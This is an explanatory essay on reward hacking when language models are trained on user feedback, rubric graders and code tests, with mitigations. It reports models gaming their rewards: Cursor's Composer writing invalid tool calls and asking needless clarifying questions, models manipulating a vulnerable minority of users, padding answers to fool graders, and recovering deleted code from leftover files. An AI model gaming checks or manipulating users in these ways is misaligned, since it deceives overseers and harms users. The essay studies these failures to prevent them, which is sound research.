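Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, so it can see what its customers do with the model's work. Its first system of this kind trained Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next change. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

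0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. At 40% the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, which is worse than making no suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of use, people accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

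Cursor now applies a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with it and turns their responses into rewards. After updating the model, the company runs tests to catch any serious decline, then releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the feedback is most useful when it concerns the current model, and over-optimisation becomes more likely as the data ages.

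In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but a kept edit is better evidence than a thumbs up because the programmer has to keep working with the code. Response time also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Composer also exploited the reward in two ways. One involved tool calls, the instructions the model writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

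In the other exploit, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some requests do need clarifying, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and without a change, the model would have edited less and less. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

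Tab's formula has the same structure, since it scores doing nothing above making a suggestion that is likely to be rejected. That is sensible for a feature that interrupts people, but a customer who asks Composer for an edit wants one. Meta's hearts pushed a model in the opposite direction, towards asking too few questions. Neither reward accounted for how useful a question was to the user, so each model moved towards the habit its reward favoured.

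### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it could target any step from data collection to the reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each attempt to cheat real users therefore helps developers find a flaw in the training system.

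This claim has some support. A programmer whose agent keeps asking needless questions will notice, and ChatGPT's users recognised the flattery within two days, when OpenAI's tests had not. Cursor's examples support the claim less well. Cursor credits monitoring with finding the needless questions and doesn't say how the broken tool calls were found. Users may well have seen the agent fail when its tool calls broke, but the training system was discarding the evidence.

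The claim is also conditional on the reward truly capturing what users want. If it does, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but that condition is the point in dispute. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. That is long enough to find out that the code doesn't run, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and the edit will count as kept until someone finds it. The company expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge a finished result.

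Advice is harder for users to judge, because bad advice often doesn't visibly fail. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. A language model flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

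The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the model's words in ways that didn't fit their own values, such as by sending a message it had drafted, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false because of the model. People seem to rate an answer lower when they have seen the harm it did, and a person who holds a false belief doesn't feel harmed by it.

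The comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, few users rate anything, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer. Still, it tests Cursor's claim almost directly for advice, and it suggests that users expose only the errors they find out about.

Whether people follow a model's advice is no better as a signal. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% said they followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. A developer who assumed that people who followed the advice were satisfied would have counted most of those conversations as successes.

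A trial like that measures benefit, but because it compares groups of people, it can't show which of a model's answers to reinforce. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction has the same problem. Han and colleagues warn that slow signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict from a single response. Whether users stay also reflects their approval, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment wanted to return to the chatbot that had flattered them.

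Average ratings can also hide harm to a minority. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Ratings would not have exposed this, because the manipulated users rated the model highly and the others had nothing to report.

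## How models learn to exploit rubric graders

Premise 4 is that rewards from rubrics, model judges and user ratings are easier to exploit than checks by a program. OpenAI's goblins and Meta's early goodbyes show that models exploit rewards for style and for user approval. A rubric reward can still fail in two ways, even though each criterion is specific and a developer can see which ones an answer was rewarded for.

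The grader may give an answer credit for a criterion it doesn't meet. In the earlier warfarin example, an answer might say that some painkillers don't mix well with blood thinners, and a lenient grader might count this as a warning about serious bleeding.

Or the grader may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. The warfarin rubric has no criterion about length, so an answer loses no points for putting the warning after two pages of general advice. *RubricArmor* (2026), a study of rubrics written by language models, points out that an answer can violate an omitted requirement without losing reward. A more accurate grader would help with the first failure but not with this one.

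### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells data for training AI, measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each field they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the rest of the training the same.

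A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers but never supplied rewards. On the untrained model's answers, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were lenient. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of the criteria, compared with 5.5% for the strong grader.

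The weak grader's scores rose sharply during training. The panel's scores for the same medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong grader, the grader's and panel's scores stayed close together. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), another Scale AI study, also describes scores that rise together and then diverge, as the model learns to raise the training judge's scores without writing better answers.

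To measure how much of the new reward is undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they find the criteria that the training grader now credits but did not credit at the previous measurement. They then calculate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the grader now credits these four criteria:

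| Criterion | Weight | Credited 25 steps ago | Panel judges that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | 3 of 3 |
| B | 4 | No | 0 of 3 |
| C | 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| D | 5 | Yes | 0 of 3 |

A, B and C are newly credited, with a total weight of 12. B, which has a weight of 4, is the only one that all three judges reject, so the rate is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. D is excluded because the grader had credited it before. Two judges reject C, but the third accepts it, so its weight isn't added to the 4. Because the rate counts only unanimous rejections, it is a cautious estimate of the panel's disagreement with the grader.

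| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong grader | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The 39% at the first measurement was probably mostly ordinary grading mistakes, since the model had hardly had time to learn from them. The rise is better evidence of exploitation, though it could also mean that the model had run out of real improvements to make, which would increase the share of undeserved credits even if their number stayed the same. But the weak grader's scores kept rising after the panel's had stopped, which suggests that the model was still learning to exploit the grader.

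Results are similar on HealthBench, which uses a different grader, GPT-4.1, and rubrics that physicians wrote. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% with further training. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%.

More capable models also learned to exploit the weak grader. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with that grader on versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger of which is more than four times the size of the original model. Both earned higher scores from the panel than the original did, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

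The panel is also made up of language models. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on other answers, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The strong grader scored about 80, and the weak one 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong grader therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The rising rates with the weak grader are harder to attribute to panel errors, because the same panel judged both kinds of run.

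The training reward was at or near its highest at the end of every run, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no sign of this and kept training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They have the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then compare the probability of each token with and without the rubric. If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the difference in natural logarithms is about −0.22. The average difference moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. With the weak grader, this progress stalled or reversed midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

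In the same test, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when it was shown the rubric. That was about twice the best score that training with the weak grader achieved when the rubric was hidden. The model could already meet most of the criteria when shown them, so much of what it had to learn was to predict what a rubric would contain. When the criteria are uncertain, including more in the answer is a safe way to guess.

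### What graders get wrong

To find out why the graders gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 errors across the four runs, then grouped the explanations. The three main kinds of error were about equally common. The examples here apply them to the warfarin question.

| Grader's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires a warning and the signs of bleeding, and the answer gives only the warning |
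| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer advises against ibuprofen, and the grader infers that it warned of bleeding |
| Matches the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer mentions stomach upset, and the grader accepts this as bleeding |

The graders had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, with an exception for lists of examples. They still credited some criteria that the answer met only in part, so clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent this error.

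The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model wrote more and more answers that were vague or incomplete in ways the grader already tended to accept, with little sign that it was inventing increasingly elaborate tricks.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder method, in which a model earned high scores from a rubric grader by claiming that its answers were correct. When a language model regraded the answers, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Late in one training run, all eight answers received full marks for 41.2% of prompts. The model could then learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts, however poor its answers were.

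### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong grader reduces the first failure, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the second in the medical run that used it. They had the panel of three models compare answers from the trained model and the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

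The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more of what a good answer should contain but got worse at everything else. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. An answer's rubric score had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false.

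The weights in the rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which penalise faults such as false statements, carried 8.6%. An answer that met every presence criterion and failed every absence criterion would still earn about 90% of the reward.

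During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so the model can learn to add it without improving its medical knowledge.

This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts that an answer about warfarin should include, but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better than RubricHub's language models, putting 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria.

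These results call for caution, partly because the judges without the rubric had instructions that favoured the original model. The judges were told to consider conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which is reasonable for medical advice. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

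Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of field and grader only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results. They also present the link between the weights and the decline in quality as a correlation. Testing whether the weights cause the decline would require training models on rubrics that differ only in the weight given to the absence criteria.

Later studies reduce the first of these doubts. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on RubricHub's medical questions with a different grader. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the original on only 10.6% of the medical test prompts and 22.1% of HealthBench's. Ryu and colleagues explain this by comparing the reward to recall in a search engine, which measures how much of the relevant material a search returns and ignores how much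 irrelevant material comes with it. They used the same judging instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, so their results are open to the same objection that these instructions favour short answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3, with three runs of each, and tested them on criteria that practising doctors had agreed on and that the training never used. The doctors' criteria cover whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, such as stating clearly that they need emergency care. The smaller model's ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the doctors' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in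 text.

This result also weakens some of the evidence for premise 3. Several of the gains from rubric training in medicine were gains in HealthBench scores, and a developer who saw only that score would have counted this model as a success. Gains on tests with an answer key, or on tasks where software can confirm the outcome, do not have this weakness.

### Why padding pays

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to adding up points across criteria. Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points with easy ones. If recognising an emergency and including a reminder to drink fluids are each worth 5 points, the model will learn to include the reminder first, because it can already write one.

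To test this incentive before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

They also tried to rule out other causes. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% hardly changed its score on the doctors' criteria, so length alone did not cause the harm. Training the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, with no reward, raised its score on those criteria to 66.3, so the data did harm only when it was used as a reward.

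Scoring the same criteria in groups, with credit only for meeting every criterion in a group, raised the score from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise what the rubrics omit. This result suggests that how a developer combines the criteria also matters, though neither explanation accounts for all of the decline.

On writing, two judges from different companies, comparing answers without a rubric, preferred the rubric-trained model to the untrained one in nearly every case. But in medicine both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in 94%. On science they disagreed almost completely.

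The study doesn't establish why writing improved. A writing model may learn to work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. The judges may also give high ratings to features that human readers don't like, as OpenAI's models did with near-gibberish. If the improvement is real, rubric rewards do the least harm in writing, one of the kinds of work that users request most often.

### Planting a flaw in the judge

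In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance, so it is hard to say when a model began to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding biases of their own. One model judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature. They used the first judge's score as the measure of real quality. In a small check, that score differed from human scores by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

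They tested four features: particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench, for a total of eight runs. In one run, the words were variations on "empower". The self-praise was often a note at the end saying the answer met the user's needs.

Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the average gap between the total reward and the first judge's score had passed one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature had passed another. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

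| Tasks | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The model never learned to exploit the bias in the other two runs, which rewarded friendly closings on the instruction tasks and the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that it rarely wrote that way on those tasks, so it had little chance to discover the bonus. It might have done so with more training.

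They explain the timing with the last column of the table, which measures whether a feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. For example, if 20% of good answers have the feature, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If a third of poor answers have it, the odds are 1 to 2, or 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.5, which means the feature is more common in poor answers. A ratio of 1 means it is equally common in both.

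On both sets of tasks, exploitation began earlier when the ratio was higher. When good answers often happen to end with a friendly phrase, training on quality makes the phrase more common, so the model receives the bonus more often. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the two parts of the reward conflicted for hundreds of steps. Six runs of one small model are not much evidence for a general rule, but exploitation began in a similar order when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

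Exploitation usually spread quickly once it began, but the fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to write. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each feature, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time.

The planted biases also reduced the quality of the work. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A bonus of 0.5 is large when the quality score runs from 0 to 1, and real biases may be weaker. But a real judge will also have several biases at once.

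In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer another way to predict which flaw a model will exploit. They studied judges that compare a mathematics answer with a reference but sometimes accept an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as correct. For each such pattern, they multiply how often the model writes it by how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose a model writes one pattern in 0.3% of its answers, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The model writes a second pattern in 4% of its answers, and the judge accepts that one 61% of the time. With 256 answers per step, as in this study, the first pattern earns about 0.7 undeserved rewards per step and the second about 6.2. The second should take over first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

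This product identified the first pattern to be exploited in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in only 6. The result fits Wang and colleagues' two runs without exploitation, since a bias that the model rarely triggers earns it little reward, even if the bias works on the judge every time.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a judge can be more accurate on ordinary answers yet easier to exploit. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy accepted the empty patterns more often than the one with 93.3%. A developer who chooses a grader by its accuracy on ordinary answers may therefore pick the more exploitable one.

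The model exploited the judge only on hard questions. GRPO gives extra weight to a passing answer when few answers pass, so an empty answer that the judge accepted on a hard question received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on an easy one. The same should apply to rubric rewards whenever the model can rarely do what a criterion requires.

The experiment was artificial in that Lyu and colleagues first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples of these patterns, which it almost never wrote by itself. Without those examples, the model did not exploit the grader in 300 steps.

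### Programs can be fooled too

Models also exploit automated checks, so evidence that they exploit rubric graders is not enough to establish premise 4. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two cases from the training of its coding agent, Composer. In some training tasks, an agent had deleted a feature from working software, and Composer had to rebuild it. The original tests determined the reward.

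In one task, Composer found a file left by a tool that checks Python code, worked out its format and recovered the definition of a deleted function from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a software interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor found both cases with the help of AI agents that monitor training. The company doesn't say how often such workarounds occurred, but it says they became more sophisticated as the model improved.

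In these cases, the rebuilt feature may have worked, as the tests indicated. The flaw was in the tasks, which still contained traces of the solution, so the model earned reward for recovering code instead of writing it. The problem is different when a grader gives credit for a warning that the answer leaves out, because the answer itself is wrong.

Weak tests are a closer parallel, since they do accept wrong work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models write code changes designed to pass the tests without fixing the problem. A change counted as a success only if it behaved differently from the project's own fix when both were run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 on 22.4%.

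Rajan also examined code changes that had passed their tests and were then used to train an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of 873 changes to be wrong, and 5.4% in a second set of training data. One wrong change in the first set added a special case for the exact position in a data structure that the test checked. These percentages are much lower than the exploitation rates for rubrics, but they count whole solutions, while the exploitation rate counts only newly credited criteria.

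In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on short programming problems. One version of each model earned rewards by passing the usual tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing a separate set of about 100 tests per problem. With the usual tests, the share of rewards that went to programs that would fail the larger set did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang contrasts this with the growing exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In the main experiment, the model trained on the usual tests ended only 0.2 percentage points behind the other version on new problems.

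The contrast supports premise 4, but only weakly. Zhang's models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, and Cursor's account suggests that stronger models find more ways to get around their tests. The exploitation rate didn't grow with the strong rubric grader either. None of these studies trained one model on the same tasks with both kinds of reward, which a direct comparison would require.

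There is better evidence that mistakes in tests are easier to confirm and repair. Rajan had a model write new tests, and kept a test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong one failed it. This produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first agent's training data. Running the code was essential. In an earlier experiment, 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote rejected the correct fix. Rajan could also check 61 of a model judge's predictions that new tests would block an exploit, and 30 of them were wrong.

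The method requires a correct fix to compare with, which developers who train on existing software often have but a customer with a new problem doesn't. A rubric criterion such as "explains the risk clearly" can't be checked by running code. Mahmoud and colleagues had to rely on three more language models to decide which credits were undeserved, and those models agreed with experts no better than the strong grader did. A developer who notices that a rubric omits something can add a criterion, but a language model must judge that criterion too and can make the same kinds of error.

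## Ways to make rubric rewards harder to exploit, and their cost

A developer can make a rubric reward harder to exploit by changing the grader, the rubric, the formula that turns marks into a reward, or the length of training. A better grader only reduces undeserved credit. If the rubric is incomplete, the developer needs better criteria or a formula that also accounts for what the criteria leave out.

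### Choosing a grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues found GPT-OSS-120B much harder to exploit as a grader than GPT-4o mini. Training with the stronger grader also did less harm when judges compared answers without a rubric. It lowered the overall rating less than half as much as training with GPT-4o mini did in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science. But even the science model trained with the stronger grader won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model.

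A good grader doesn't have to be large. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel of newer models on about 90% of criteria, compared with 92% for GPT-OSS-120B, which has six times as many parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel on only 62% of the medical criteria, and when it disagreed, it almost always gave too much credit.

The grader's price matters because it marks every answer at every training step. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that marking 1,000 answers to HealthBench questions costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. At those prices, grading a run of 100 steps with 960 answers per step would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Most of the saving comes from Gemma's lower price per token.

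The team, from ETH Zurich and the company Handshake AI, tested 52 models as graders and chose 12 to use in training. With these graders, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the largest Qwen3 model on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the trained models but never supplied rewards.

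The 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 0.010 lower (out of 1) with Gemma 4 26B as the grader than with whichever grader did best. Grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than with the three expensive models. Choosing the cheapest grader that was at least 80% accurate saved 99.7%, but achieved only 46% of the available improvement on a mixture of easy and hard HealthBench questions.

A grader's agreement with the expensive models was a poor predictor of how well it would train a model. GPT oss 20B agreed with them on 84% of criteria and Grok 4.20 on 78%, yet the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B and 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20. The two smaller models scored slightly lower after training with GPT oss 20B than before.

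Very weak graders did more damage. LFM2 24B agreed with the expensive models only about half the time, and the smallest model trained with it ended up writing answers about one token long. Qwen3 8B's failure was more surprising because it agreed on about 76% of criteria. All three models trained with it finished well below their starting scores, including the 8-billion-parameter model, which graded itself and fell from 0.33 to 0.11. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. A developer may therefore have to train with a grader to learn whether it is good enough.

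Plesner and colleagues compared final scores and did not test for exploitation, so their main result need not contradict the finding that models exploit weak graders. A model can exploit its grader and still improve overall, as Mahmoud and colleagues' model did on HealthBench even with GPT-4o mini as the grader. GPT-4o mini was also not one of the 12 graders that Plesner and colleagues tested. They picked Gemma after seeing how well the models trained with it had scored, which a developer starting a new project could not do.

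Their training runs were also shorter, with about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini, the panel's scores rose until step 250 and then began to fall. The two studies used different numbers of answers per step, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but longer runs on HealthBench and PRBench might have shown a similar decline.

The expensive models also scored answers against rubrics, so they would not have penalised padding unless a criterion covered it. Average answers on PRBench grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. The study shows that a cheap grader can raise rubric scores about as well as a more expensive one, but it does not establish whether the extra text was useful or the answers were better.

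### Testing and repairing the rubric

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubrics written by language models reward a dishonest answer. Each of their 169 main tasks pairs a few documents with a question they can't settle. One task calls for a single, definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients, so the honest answer is that they don't support any figure.

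Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task in which one criterion gave full credit for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. A model trained on this reward would learn to make up a number.

In each test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marks both this answer and an honest one. Opus 5 also checks the answer it wrote against a list of permitted and forbidden claims that the rubric writer did not have. The rubric fails if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

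Rubrics written by eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on the model. On 45 harder tasks, even the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time. That rate is inflated because Qin and colleagues chose tasks on which rubrics from at least two of three models had already failed. Rubrics based on the hidden lists failed on none of the 45, so sound rubrics were possible. Adding safety instructions to the rubric writer's prompt did not close the gap.

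The failure rate depends heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping one model's 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and the marks the same. The failure rate was 33.3% with one checker, 75.6% with another and 66.7% with a third. All three flagged the same 15 answers, which makes those failures more believable, though the checkers also used the same lists.

A developer can use similar attacks to repair a rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

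The RubricArmor method has a language model deliberately write a faulty answer that gets full marks under the rubric. A grader confirms the full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The software accepts the revision only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs up to seven times for each prompt.

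Yang and colleagues tested RubricArmor's rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On average across nine test sets, the rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. The figure was 72.8% when the method wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, so the attempts to exploit it accounted for much of the gain. Training with RubricArmor's rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models.

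Six of the nine test sets cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, where the right answer is often clear. On the two sets of ordinary conversation, repaired rubrics did about 4 points better than rubrics written in a single attempt, compared with almost 13 points on one of the mathematics sets. A single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled every role in the repair process, so any fault it can't detect will stay in the rubric.

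### Revising the rubric during training

Repairing a rubric before training can't cover every trick that a model will learn. DR Tulu, the research model described earlier, added criteria during training by comparing its own answers with each other. *CARE* instead compares the model's best answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance after being shown the rubric.

At each training step, the method takes the highest-scoring answer to a prompt, because an answer that exploits the rubric is likely to score high. A judge then checks whether the answer met each criterion in substance, as the reference does, for every criterion it was credited with. Suppose a criterion requires an answer about warfarin to suggest asking a pharmacist about another painkiller. The reference names a specific painkiller to ask about, but the model has learned to end every paragraph with "ask your pharmacist".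 The judge could rewrite the criterion to require a named painkiller, or add a rule against empty repetition. An answer that breaks an added rule of this kind gets no reward.

If the judge finds no exploitation, it turns the most important real difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion. That difference can favour either answer, so the model isn't limited to imitating GPT-4.1.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 9,000 requests that people sent to chatbots. *CARE* did better than the rival methods on three benchmarks of instruction following and general requests. It was the only method whose win rate against GPT-4.1's answers, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro, kept improving over 300 training steps.

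The method needs a reliable initial rubric and at least one valid reference answer. The researchers kept only those of 10,000 requests for which two other models accepted GPT-4.1's answer, so the results may not hold for requests that GPT-4.1 handles badly. The judge also has to make an extra comparison for each prompt at every step. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, makes this comparison and grades the answers, so it may miss an exploit for the same reason that it gave the answer credit.

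### Counting what the criteria leave out

Another approach is to change the reward formula. Absence criteria, which penalise faults, carry less than a tenth of the weight in RubricHub's rubrics, so the simplest change is to increase their weight. Ryu and colleagues tested this and several other rewards on the same model, with the same medical questions and grader. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, without seeing a rubric.

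| Reward | Rubric weight earned | Win rate, medical test | Win rate, HealthBench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| New criteria at every step | 38.7% | 10.6% | 22.1% | 8,736 |
| Comparison of whole answers | 27.5% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 3,584 |
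| FORK | 32.5% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

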